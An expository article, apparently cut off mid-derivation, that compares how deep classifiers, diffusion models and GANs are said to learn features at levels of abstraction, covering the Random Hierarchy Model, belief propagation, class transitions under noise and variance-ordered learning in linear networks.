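# Hierarchical feature learning in deep networks, diffusion models and GANs

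## Layers, noise levels and latent directions, and four meanings of abstraction

Hierarchical feature learning is when a machine-learning model learns to represent its data at several levels, with simple features such as edges at one level and complex ones such as faces at another. Researchers first described it in deep neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern image and language systems. They have since applied the phrase to programs that generate images, where it is unclear whether it means the same thing.

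*Exploring the Energy Landscape of RBMs* (Toledo-Marin, Maiti and colleagues, 2025), a paper about restricted Boltzmann machines, a much older kind of model, makes the broadest form of the claim, that in hierarchical learning "different pieces of deep learning models learn different levels of abstraction". It cites one study for each of three families of model. For deep networks, it cites *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that deeper layers learn more complex features. For diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, it cites *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) as evidence that features of different levels appear at different times during denoising. For generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random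 numbers into images in one pass, it cites *Using Deep LSD to build operators in GANs latent space* (Toledo-Marín and Glazier, 2021) as evidence that each class of image clusters around a few directions in the generator's input space.

Toledo-Marin and colleagues add to these the model they study, the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), an early generative model with one visible and one hidden layer joined by a single weight matrix. During training, the main directions of that matrix line up with the directions along which the data vary most, which they call "similar to hierarchical learning".

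The paper is mostly about physics and covers all this in one paragraph, so it would be unfair to judge that paragraph as a worked-out theory. The paragraph is useful because it puts in one place the usually unstated assumption that layers, noise levels and latent directions all sort features by the same kind of level.

### How the three kinds of model work

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that input, and they become the input to the next layer. A layer's depth is its position in the chain, counted from the input. The convolutional networks that Alsallakh and colleagues studied use small filters that slide across the image,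 and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the network's error on a set of examples. One pass through the whole set is an epoch.

The non-linear step is essential because two linear operations in a row amount to a single linear operation (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012, *Representation Learning*). A stack of purely linear layers therefore cannot compute anything more abstract than one layer can.

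A diffusion model starts from damaged images. To train one, engineers take a real image x_0 and mix it with random noise:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · noise

Here t is the noise level, and a_t is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. When a_t is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. When a_t is 0.01, the image keeps only a tenth of its strength and the result looks like static. A network learns to estimate a slightly cleaner version of x_t, given x_t and t. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, from high noise to low.

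Researchers can study this process with a forward-backward experiment, in which they add noise to a real image up to a chosen level, denoise it and compare the result with the original. If they add only a little noise, an image of a leopard comes back nearly unchanged. The class transition is the noise level at which the image comes back as something other than a leopard.

A diffusion model normally uses the same network, with the same weights, at every noise level. The phrase "different pieces" therefore fits noise levels badly, because a noise level is closer to a condition under which the whole network runs than to a component such as a layer.

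A GAN has two networks. The generator turns a latent vector, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator takes in real and generated images and estimates which are real. Training alternates between them, adjusting the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more. In the GAN that Toledo-Marín and Glazier trained, the latent vector holds 100 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the output is a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of the 100 numbers, but after training there are often latent directions, which are lines through the latent space along which the output changes in a recognisable way. In an earlier GAN that generated faces, adding and subtracting latent vectors could remove sunglasses or change hair colour.

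### Eigenvectors, principal components and two measuring tools

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes the vector's direction. An eigenvector of the matrix is a vector that the multiplication only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor.

Suppose we record the brightness of two neighbouring pixels across many photographs and find that each has a variance of 5. Their covariance is 4, which is positive because neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together. The covariance matrix then has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is nine times the original vector, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives the same vector back, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (5, 4), which points in a different direction, so (1, 0) is not an eigenvector.

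The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the principal components of the data, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the data vary along them. In the example, the total variance is 10, with 9 along the direction in which both pixels brighten together and 1 along the direction in which one brightens while the other darkens. The high-variance direction is a uniform patch and the low-variance direction is a tiny edge, which may help explain why size and variance are easy to confuse in photographs.

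The word "eigenvector" also means different things for the RBM and the GAN. The RBM's eigenvectors come from its weight matrix and are ranked by their singular values (the counterpart of eigenvalues for a matrix that need not be square). For the GAN, Toledo-Marín and Glazier average latent vectors of the same digit, then make the averages perpendicular to get what they call quasi-eigenvectors. These are eigenvectors of a matrix that has the same eigenvalue in every direction, so the eigenvalues don't rank them, and any other vector in the latent space would also be an eigenvector of that matrix.

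Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Its value is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Sclocchi and colleagues use it to compare a layer's activations for an original image with its activations for the image that a forward-backward experiment returns.

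A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, trained on the activations of a single layer without changing the network. If a probe can tell cats from dogs, the distinction is easy to read from that layer's activations, but this does not prove that the network uses it.

### Four meanings of "level of abstraction"

Bengio and colleagues give two accounts of abstraction in one paragraph of their review. They first write that more abstract concepts can often be built from less abstract ones. A few lines later, they write that more abstract representations detect categories covering "more varied phenomena". Being built from parts and covering more kinds of things are different relations, and they produce different hierarchies.

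One meaning of abstraction is compositional level, a feature's place in a hierarchy of parts and wholes. Sclocchi and colleagues use this meaning when they split a picture of a snow leopard into a head and paws, the head into ears, eyes and mouth, and those into edges. They call these features at different levels of abstraction.

Category level is a label's place in a hierarchy of kinds. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) gave the standard definition in psychology: the more inclusive a category is within its taxonomy, the higher its level of abstraction. Furniture is more abstract than chair, which is more abstract than kitchen chair.

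Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, distinguish kinds, which fit the frame "is a" (a dog is an animal), from parts, which fit the frame "has a" (a dog has a leg). They also found that the two hierarchies are linked at a middle level of generality. Among the attributes people listed for everyday objects, parts made up 20% for very general categories such as tool, 64% for middle-level categories such as hammer and saw, and 60% for specific kinds such as claw hammer. Middle-level categories differ from one another mainly in their parts, while more specific kinds share their parts and differ in other ways. So a detector for parts will help a network tell a chair from a lamp much more than it will help it tell a kitchen chair from a living-room chair.

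A single feature can also belong to both the part-whole hierarchy and the category hierarchy. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) gives the example of a hooked beak, which is part of a bird and also identifies a type of bird. The paper proposes dividing a vector into sections for the part-whole levels, then dividing each section into subsections that run from general to specific. In the resulting grid, "head", "cat's head" and "leopard's head" share a part-whole level but differ in category level. If a grid is the right picture, a single ordering of layers or noise levels cannot capture both hierarchies.

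Even the part-whole reading needs care when applied to neural networks. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the part-whole hierarchy of objects from the feature hierarchy that networks typically have, because a part of an object is itself an object that a system must first separate from the rest of the scene. A layer may respond to eyes everywhere in an image without representing which head each eye belongs to.

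Spatial scale is the size of a pattern in the image. Coarse patterns, such as a dark lower half under a bright sky, have low spatial frequency, and fine ones, such as fur, have high frequency. In an early account of forward-backward experiments, which used this meaning, only large-scale features were expected to survive heavy noise. Sclocchi and colleagues disagree, because in their images small features of the original can survive even when the animal's class changes.

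A direction's variance rank is its place when directions are sorted by how much the data, or the generated images, vary along them. Unlike the other three meanings of abstraction, it is defined only for a collection, because a single photograph has no variance. The same pattern may rank high among holiday snapshots and low among passport photos.

Suppose a large and mixed collection of pictures includes a photograph of a leopard lying on a branch. We can place some of the photograph's features on all four scales.

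| Feature | Compositional level | Category level | Spatial scale | Variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of an eyelid | Bottom | None | Very fine | Very low |
| Eye | Middle | None (an eye is not a kind of leopard) | Fine | Low |
| Leopard | Top | Near the bottom, under cat, mammal and animal | No single size | No single direction |
| Animal | Top, since it names the same whole | Near the top | No single size | No single direction |
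| Overall brightness | None | None | Coarsest | Probably first |

Most of the difficulty comes from the row for "leopard", because the species is at the top of the part-whole hierarchy but near the bottom of the hierarchy of kinds. This matters for the experiments because ImageNet, the standard test set for image classifiers, takes its labels from the noun hierarchy of the dictionary database WordNet. Alsallakh and colleagues note that the 1,000 classes in ImageNet's best-known version are all leaf nodes, the most specific entries. "The class" in such an experiment is therefore the most abstract thing in the image by the part-whole definition, but the least abstract label available by the definition based on kinds.

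Different meanings of abstraction can conflict, as the study that Toledo-Marin and colleagues cite for deep networks shows. It mainly found that early layers can already separate broad groups of classes, while later layers separate individual classes. Abstraction in the sense of Rosch and colleagues falls with depth here, because the categories become narrower. But if the later layers separate classes by assembling larger parts, abstraction in the compositional sense rises.

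The four meanings conflict in other rows too. Brightness is the coarsest feature of the photograph and probably the one with the most variance, but it isn't part of the leopard and is almost no help in identifying the species. A leopard's coat differs from a jaguar's mainly in whether the dark rosettes have small spots inside them, so telling two species apart can depend on a fine pattern that contributes almost nothing to the variance of a photo collection.

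The scales disagree in these cases, but in ordinary photographs they often agree. A head is larger than its eyes, so compositional level and spatial scale rise together within an object, and large patches of colour tend to carry more variance than small ones. This agreement makes the evidence hard to interpret, because an experiment that finds large, high-variance wholes settling before small, low-variance parts has not yet shown which mattered: compositional level, spatial scale or variance.

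*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan, 2026) gives the class transition a second interpretation by treating the noise level as a category level. It starts from the series collie, dog, mammal, animal and matches the noise level to depth in a tree of concepts, citing Sclocchi's team for the point at which the class becomes fixed. The tree comes from the peaks of the noisy data distribution, which merge as noise increases. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) shows this merging on small pictures of clothing, where peaks that preserve single items at low noise give way to broad, class-like prototypes at high noise.

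Both readings predict that the class settles before the details, but they differ on categories broader than the class. On the category reading, "animal" should settle at a higher noise level than "leopard". The artificial data that Sclocchi and colleagues analyse have no broader categories, because each class is a random pick from an unordered list, so their theory doesn't predict when such categories would settle.

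The GAN finding is harder to place on any of the four scales. Its latent directions separate the ten digits, but no digit is a kind of another or a part of another. Separating them therefore distinguishes classes and does not show that the directions correspond to levels of abstraction.

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses "abstraction" in a fifth sense, borrowed from neuroscience, to mean how consistent a concept's direction is across contexts. In its toy setting of coloured shapes, the abstraction score is the cosine similarity between the vector from circle to square among red items and the corresponding vector among blue items. A score of 1 means that the shapes differ in the same direction among blue items as among the red items used to train a shape probe. Yang and colleagues prove that this score increases with depth in linear networks. The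 score measures how consistently a network encodes one concept and does not rank concepts in a hierarchy.

### Three kinds of order

Hierarchies also differ in what their features are ordered by. Features can be ordered by their place in a trained model, as with the layers of a classifier or the ranked directions of an RBM. They can also be ordered by generation step, as with the noise levels of a diffusion model, or by when they are learned during training.

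In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a hierarchy of learning dynamics, which unfolds during training, from a hierarchy of representation, which runs through the layers. They add a hierarchy of model complexity, which concerns how elaborate a function the whole network computes. None of the three covers the steps of generation, so applying the idea to a diffusion model's steps from noise to image would need a separate argument.

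These orders are easy to confuse because the verb "learn" loosely fits all of them. Alsallakh and colleagues report both an order across layers and an order in training time. Early layers separate broad groups after a few epochs, whereas later layers need many more. Toledo-Marin and colleagues cite an RBM result about training time, but their own test concerns the parts of a trained RBM. They rotate its directions and look at the resulting images. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) describes an order in training time alone. In a two-layer linear model, the time needed to learn one mode of the data (roughly, one cluster) is inversely proportional to that mode's weight, so a mode with half the weight takes about twice as long.

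The order in which a model learns features need not match the order in which it uses them. A diffusion model determines the class before the detail when it generates, but not merely because it learned them in that order, since training usually mixes all noise levels from the first batch. A model could also learn coarse patterns before fine ones and then, once trained, use both at once, as an RBM does when it multiplies by its single matrix.

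There are four competing explanations for such orderings. The first is that the hierarchy is in the data, because images really are made of parts. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) supports this view by proving that a standard kind of deep network, when trained layer by layer, can learn hierarchical functions. A simpler explanation is that models first learn the patterns that account for the most variance in the data, whether or not anything in the data has parts. Ziyin and colleagues propose symmetry breaking, in which interchangeable parameters of a network become distinct during training, and each such change allows the network to learn further structure. The last explanation is that engineers choose the layers, the noise schedule and the latent space, and these choices may impose an order before the model has processed any images.

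## The view that the hierarchy lies in the data

Models may sort features into levels because images and sentences consist of parts within parts. The physicist Matthieu Wyart and his collaborators, among them Antonio Sclocchi, Alessandro Favero and Francesco Cagnetta, have developed this explanation in detail. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) observes that deep networks learn tasks with a great many input variables, even though such tasks in general need far more data than anyone could collect, and concludes that any data the networks can learn must have a hidden structure.

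Learning an arbitrary function requires examples close to every possible input, and the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This problem is called the curse of dimensionality. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 50. An arbitrary task of that dimension would need roughly e^50 examples, or more than 10^21, while ImageNet has about 10^7.

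This gap could also close if the images lay on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, or if the label depended on only a few weighted sums of pixels. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that neither structure explains why depth helps. Kernel methods, which compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity and learn no features, can already exploit smoothness, and a network with one hidden layer can find a few weighted sums. A hierarchy of parts would make every layer of a deep network useful.

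Tomaso Poggio and colleagues had earlier made a mathematical argument for depth using compositional functions, which combine a few variables at a time. For example, a function of eight variables might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two, which takes only seven functions of two variables each. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Poggio's group showed that deep networks can represent such functions with far fewer parameters than shallow ones. But a network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it from examples, so Wyart's group asked how many examples training takes.

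If the view is right, a layer's depth and a diffusion model's noise level both correspond to position in a single tree of parts. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) make the stronger claim that a learner has to rebuild the tree to learn from a number of examples that grows only polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the input's length.

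### The Random Hierarchy Model

Nobody has a complete list of the parts in ImageNet's photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore designed artificial data whose parts they knew exactly, and called it the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM). In its simplest version, it works like this:

1. Choose the number of levels L and an alphabet of v symbols for each level. The symbols at the top are the class labels.
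2. For every symbol above the bottom level, draw m rules at random. Each rule replaces the symbol with a string of s symbols from the level below. No string may belong to two different symbols.
3. To make an example, pick a class label and replace it using one of its m rules, chosen at random. Do the same to each of the s symbols that result, and continue down to the bottom.

The finished example is a string of s^L symbols. With s = 2 and L = 3, one label becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. A network receives only the final string and, for classification, its label. The m strings that can replace the same symbol are synonyms. In a picture, the front and side views of a head might be synonyms for "head".

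There are v^s possible strings of length s, and the rules at each level use mv of them. The fraction in use is therefore

f = mv / v^s = m / v^(s−1).

When f is 1, every string is legal and the data have little structure. When f is small, most strings are illegal, so noise that alters a symbol usually makes the string illegal.

In these data, a symbol ℓ levels above the bottom always covers s^ℓ positions, so spatial scale increases with compositional level, as it does in many photographs.

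### Belief propagation

If noise has corrupted some of the bottom symbols, an algorithm called belief propagation can calculate the exact probability of every symbol at every level, given the noisy string. This is possible because the rules form a tree. The algorithm makes one pass up the tree and one pass down.

A grammar with two symbols per level can illustrate the method. Its rules are A → ab and B → ba, so the strings aa and bb are illegal. Suppose the data is noisy and, looking at each symbol separately, we are 90% sure that the first is a and 60% sure that the second is a. Choosing the more likely symbol at each position would then give the illegal string aa.

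On the upward pass, the algorithm scores each possible parent by multiplying the probabilities of its children. A scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and B scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives A a probability of about 0.86. The algorithm passes the rescaled scores to the next level as a message and repeats the calculation there, continuing until it reaches the class.

On the downward pass, the algorithm starts at the top, with all classes equally likely, and sends each symbol a message that combines the evidence from its parent and its siblings. In the example, the message to the second symbol favours b by 0.9 to 0.1. Multiplying this by the symbol's own evidence and rescaling gives b a probability of about 0.86, so the evidence about its neighbour has reversed the original reading.

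Sclocchi and colleagues use belief propagation as an ideal diffusion model. Their program calculates the probabilities for a noisy string, draws a class at random according to its probability, then draws the symbols below it one at a time, updating the probabilities after each draw. This produces a new bottom string, just as a forward-backward experiment on a photograph produces a new photograph. Unlike a trained network, the program is given the rules and doesn't have to learn them.

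### Why the class disappears at a threshold

To find out when the class survives, Sclocchi and colleagues simplify the noise to a single number, the corruption ε. Every bottom symbol keeps a share 1 − ε of belief in its true value and spreads the rest evenly over the alphabet, so the probability of the true symbol is p = 1 − ε + ε/v. Averaging over the random choice of rules, they calculate the probability p′ of the true symbol one level up:

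p′ = [p^s + f · ((m − 1)/(mv − 1)) · (1 − p^s)] / [p^s + f · (1 − p^s)]

p^s is the probability that all s children are correct, and 1 − p^s is the probability that at least one is wrong. Only a fraction f of the strings with a wrong symbol are legal, and the algorithm discards the rest. Of the legal wrong strings, a fraction (m − 1)/(mv − 1) are synonyms of the true string, which still lead to the right parent. The formula divides the weight of the strings that lead to the right parent by the weight of all legal strings.

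Suppose each child has a small probability δ of being wrong. The probability that at least one of the s children is wrong is about sδ, and the error goes undetected only if the wrong string is legal, which has probability of about f. The parent is therefore wrong with probability of about sfδ. When sf is 0.5, a 1% error rate shrinks to about 0.5% at the next level and 0.25% at the one after. When sf is 1.5, it grows to about 1.5% and then 2.25%.

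This is why a class transition exists only when sf is below 1. Above 1, even slight corruption grows as it moves up the tree, so in a very tall tree the class cannot be recovered at any noise level. Below 1, small errors die out, but heavy corruption is still too much to correct. An unstable fixed point separates these two outcomes. It is a value of p that the formula returns unchanged, but any small departure from it grows.

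Sclocchi and colleagues test the case v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2. Here f = 8/32 = 0.25 and sf = 0.5. The unstable fixed point is near p = 0.293, which corresponds to a corruption of about 0.73. Applying the formula repeatedly from either side of it gives the following probabilities for the true symbol:

| Levels above the bottom | Starting at p = 0.35 (corruption 0.67) | Starting at p = 0.25 (corruption 0.77) |
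|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.376 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.541 | 0.138 |
| 6 | 0.735 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.901 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.031 |

The starting points differ by only 0.1, but after ten levels one class is almost certain and the other is no more likely than a random guess among 32 symbols. Each added level makes the transition sharper. The formula leaves out the differences between random sets of rules, but it closely matched the results when Sclocchi and colleagues ran exact belief propagation on a ten-level tree.

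Photographs have no list of rules from which to calculate f. A sharp class transition in real images is consistent with sf being below 1, but nobody has used the parts of real objects to predict where the transition occurs, as the formula does for the RHM.

### Why small parts can outlast the whole

Each bottom symbol has its own noisy reading, which worsens gradually as noise increases, so the bottom symbols change smoothly. The class changes abruptly because it has no reading of its own, and all the evidence about it comes up through L levels, each of which pushes the probability further towards certainty or towards chance.

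In the right-hand column of the table, the probability of the original class has fallen to chance. But a bottom symbol's own reading still gives the true value a probability of 0.25, eight times the chance rate, so many of the original symbols will remain in the new string. This is possible because the same symbol can appear in the rules of many different parents, just as similar eyes can belong to a leopard or a wolf.

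The order reverses at lower noise. In the left-hand column, the class is nearly certain but the bottom symbols are still uncertain, because knowing a parent leaves eight possible synonymous strings. The probability curves for the class and the bottom symbols, plotted against noise, cross near the transition. The rule that large features survive noise and small ones do not does not account for this crossing.

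In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) also derive a prediction about which symbols change together. When a high-level symbol changes, the whole block of symbols beneath it is likely to change too. At low noise, the changed blocks are small and scattered. As the noise approaches the class transition, higher-level symbols change and the blocks grow. In their calculations for the same v, m and s, with nine levels, the typical block was largest at a corruption of about 0.74, very close to the formula's 0.73.

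They found a similar peak in diffusion models of text and images, but not in artificial Gaussian data that had correlations over many distances and no hierarchy of parts. This comparison matters because the RHM alone cannot separate the effects of parts from those of sizes. They call the tree and spatial frequency descriptions "complementary", with frequencies describing the geometry of pixels and the tree describing meaningful parts such as eyes and mouths.

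### What classifiers learn from hierarchical data

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to predict the class of RHM strings. Convolutional networks with one more layer than the tree has levels needed about n_c · m^L examples, where n_c is the number of classes, to bring the error below a tenth of that of random guessing. Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on convolution.

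They explain the number by counting. A network could discover synonyms by noting how often each short string appears in each class, because synonyms have the same frequencies. The random rules make any given string slightly more common in some classes than in others. The relative size of this preference is about √(mv / m^L), so it gets weaker with every added level. With P training examples, a given string appears at a given position in a given class about P / (n_c · m · v) times, and the random error in that count has a relative size of √(n_c · m · v / P). The preference becomes detectable when the two are equal, which happens at

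P = n_c · m^L.

Since the input has s^L symbols, this number grows only as a power of the input's length. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with the length, and the two-layer networks in the experiments needed to train on a substantial fraction of them.

They swapped strings for their synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed. They divided this change by the average difference between two unrelated inputs, so a score of 0 means that the swap doesn't change the layer's activations. In a trained network, swapping synonyms at the lowest level had no effect from the second layer onwards, swapping those one level higher had none from the third layer onwards, and so on. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, describes the benefit as removing differences that are irrelevant to the task, layer by layer. Once a layer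 represents eight versions of a head in the same way, the layers above have a much smaller problem to solve.

Two failures support the idea that learning depends on this process. Deep networks trained in a "lazy" regime, in which they learn no new features, needed exponentially many examples even when their architecture matched the tree. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every string equally common in every class, ordinary deep networks did little better than guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings.

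The second failure also limits the view, because the data still had a perfect hierarchy of parts. The networks could not learn it because the local statistics no longer gave any information about the class. Hierarchy helps only if the parts are also correlated with what the network has to predict. The failures also do not prove that every efficient learner must rebuild the tree, since they involve only a few kinds of network.

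Cagnetta and colleagues apply their formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol, they estimate that learning the task takes roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which they find comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak evidence because they chose numbers of levels and synonyms that seemed reasonable instead of measuring them. With 15 synonyms, adding a fourth level would raise the estimate to about 500,000.

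The most direct link between layers and noise levels comes from a convolutional network that Sclocchi and colleagues trained on 300,000 RHM strings with L = 7, s = 2, v = 16 and m = 4, out of more than 10^77 possible strings. The network classified new strings with 99.2% accuracy. Its training set was slightly larger than the 16 × 4^7 = 262,144 examples that the formula for P gives.

They then corrupted strings that the network had not trained on, used belief propagation to draw new ones, and compared the network's activations for the original and new strings by cosine similarity. As noise increased, the similarity declined smoothly in the early layers but dropped sharply around the class transition in the last layers. The curves crossed, so the early layers had the highest similarity beyond the transition. The curves did not cross in a comparable test on data drawn from two Gaussian clusters.

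In this experiment, depth and noise level do reveal the same tree, which we know because the researchers built it. But they also gave the network seven layers to match the tree's seven levels, so the layers were unlikely to follow any other arrangement. The denoising program also had the rules from the start.

### How diffusion models acquire deeper levels

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, removed the second advantage. They trained diffusion models on RHM strings without giving the models the rules. They then generated 1,024 new strings from each model and counted how many obeyed the rules at each level.

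Models trained on few examples produced strings that followed only the lowest-level rules, while models trained on more examples also followed higher-level ones. With an intermediate amount of data, the models produced strings whose neighbouring symbols fitted together but which made no sense as a whole. The same order appeared when the researchers supplied fresh examples throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set. They also report a similar progression in diffusion models trained on text and on ImageNet.

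Their explanation is that a diffusion model can group strings by the contexts they appear in. "Sofa" and "couch" occur among similar words, so a program can guess without a dictionary that they are interchangeable. Once a model represents such synonyms the same way, it can find groups of groups that share a context, and so build the tree from the bottom up.

The higher groups are harder to find. The correlation needed to learn the rules at level ℓ has a size of about 1/√(v³ · m^(ℓ+2)), while the random error from P training examples is about 1/√(v² · m · P). Setting them equal gives

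P = v · m^(ℓ+1).

Each additional level therefore requires m times as much data. In experiments with two-level trees, the number of examples the diffusion models needed grew with m as the formula predicts. A simple clustering program that used only these correlations showed the same growth. This is good evidence that the correlations limit how fast a diffusion model can learn, although it doesn't show that the model carries out the same clustering steps.

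Cagnetta and colleagues found that the classifiers, by contrast, became insensitive to synonyms at all levels at about the same training-set size. A likely reason is that a classifier has to relate the bottom strings to the class label, at the far end of the tree. This correlation is the weakest, so a training set large enough to detect it is also large enough to detect the stronger correlations higher up. A diffusion model has to predict individual bottom symbols, and the strongest clues to a symbol are its immediate neighbours.

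So the same tree can produce an order across layers whether or not the network learns the tree's levels in order. If a network learns small parts before large ones, that may be due as much to its training task as to the data.

### Ambiguous rules and varying trees

In the RHM, every symbol has exactly s children in fixed places, and every string has a single possible parent. Photographs break these assumptions. A head may show two eyes, one or none, objects hide parts of one another, and the same dark disc could be an eye or a button. Sclocchi and colleagues acknowledge that when other researchers broke images down into wavelets, which are small wave patterns at different scales, the resulting structure was not a tree. They suggest that the choice of wavelets as the components could explain this.

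Parley and colleagues give the fullest reply so far. In their version of the RHM, a symbol can become either two or three symbols, so a tree with L levels has between 2^L and 3^L symbols at the bottom. A learner no longer knows where one part ends and the next begins. The string abc might be one three-symbol part, or it might be the two-symbol part ab followed by the start of another. English has similar ambiguities. In a sentence that begins "The complex houses", "houses" may be the verb.

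They prove that a step-by-step algorithm can still recover the rules when the alphabet is very large. The algorithm measures how strongly each pair of adjacent symbols is correlated with the class. Pairs produced by a rule have stronger correlations than other pairs, and those with the same parent have the same pattern of correlations, so the algorithm can group them. It does the same for triples, after subtracting the correlations that are due to the pairs inside them. Then it replaces the pairs and triples it has found with their parents and moves up a level.

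From this they predict how many examples a deep network needs:

P = (2 / p₂²)^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1)

Here m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules for each parent, and p₂ is the probability that a symbol splits into two. If both kinds of split are equally likely, each added level multiplies the data requirement by 8 · m₂, compared with m in the original RHM. Uncertainty about where the parts begin and end therefore requires much more data, but the requirement still grows only as a power of the typical input length.

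The prediction held up well in tests. With few rules, the predicted number of examples grows as v², and both convolutional networks and transformers followed this growth. With more rules and three levels, it grows as v⁵, and the convolutional networks followed that too. When Parley and colleagues added so many rules that one string could belong to several classes, the networks' loss approached the lowest value any classifier could reach.

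This answers the narrow objection that the theory works only for fixed, unambiguous trees, but it does less to show that the theory applies to photographs. The new data are still strings generated by trees whose branches all have the same number of levels, and nothing in them corresponds to one object hiding another. The experiments also concern classification, so they don't establish that a class transition still occurs in a diffusion model when the trees vary. Parley and colleagues add that their theory describes an algorithm rather than gradient descent, the procedure that trains the networks. In their study of correlated blocks, Sclocchi and colleagues concede that real grammar may require models with context-dependent rules.

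### Extensions to language

Researchers also use the RHM to study transformers. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), a small transformer trains on 2^28 RHM sentences of 32 symbols each. Belief propagation gives the exact probability of each next symbol, so the researchers know the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows for English. Some evidence suggests that transformers learn a method like belief propagation. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), a single final layer can replace the downward pass of belief propagation for sentences from fixed trees, and trained transformers can learn this solution.

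Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) move from artificial grammars to real text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Earlier work on the RHM had suggested that more data allow a model to use longer contexts, because distant words are only weakly correlated and weak correlations take many examples to detect. In real text, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its final value roughly as n^(−γ).

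With P tokens of training data, random error in the measured correlations is about 1/√P, so a model can detect correlations up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, β is 0.88, so ten times as much data should extend the usable context by a factor of about 3.7. If a model quickly learns to make good use of whatever context it can detect, its loss should approach the limit as P^(−γ/(2β)).

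The formula predicts exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, without being fitted to the learning curves. The researchers then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the losses fell at rates consistent with both predictions. The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. The researchers leave open whether the same relation holds for the largest commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

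This is the strongest quantitative result on natural data to come out of the research on the RHM, but its formula contains no tree, only the rates at which correlation and uncertainty decline with distance. A hierarchy of parts can produce such declines, which is why the researchers looked for them, but the formula would give the same prediction for a text with the same two rates and no hierarchy. The result therefore supports the claim that models learn short-range structure before long-range structure more directly than it supports the claim that language is a tree.

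## The view that models learn patterns in order of variance

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a tree of parts, is that models first learn the patterns that account for the most variance in their data, and that these patterns survive noise longest because their variance is high. In photographs, high-variance patterns are usually large and simple, so an ordering by variance alone could look like a hierarchy of abstraction.

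The view also has the practical advantage that anyone can compute a dataset's covariance matrix and use its eigenvalues to predict an order before training a model. By contrast, the rules that would make up a tree for ImageNet are unknown.

### Learning order in a deep linear network

The mathematics comes from one of the simplest networks with more than one layer. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, removed the non-linear steps from a network with one hidden layer, so that its output is

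y = W₂W₁x.

The network is linear, but its training is non-linear because the output depends on the product of two sets of weights that change at the same time.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, training depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s is the strength of the link.

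For a single mode, let a be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and b the weight from the hidden layer to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. Gradient descent changes the two weights as follows, where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate:

τ · da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ · db/dt = a(s − ab)

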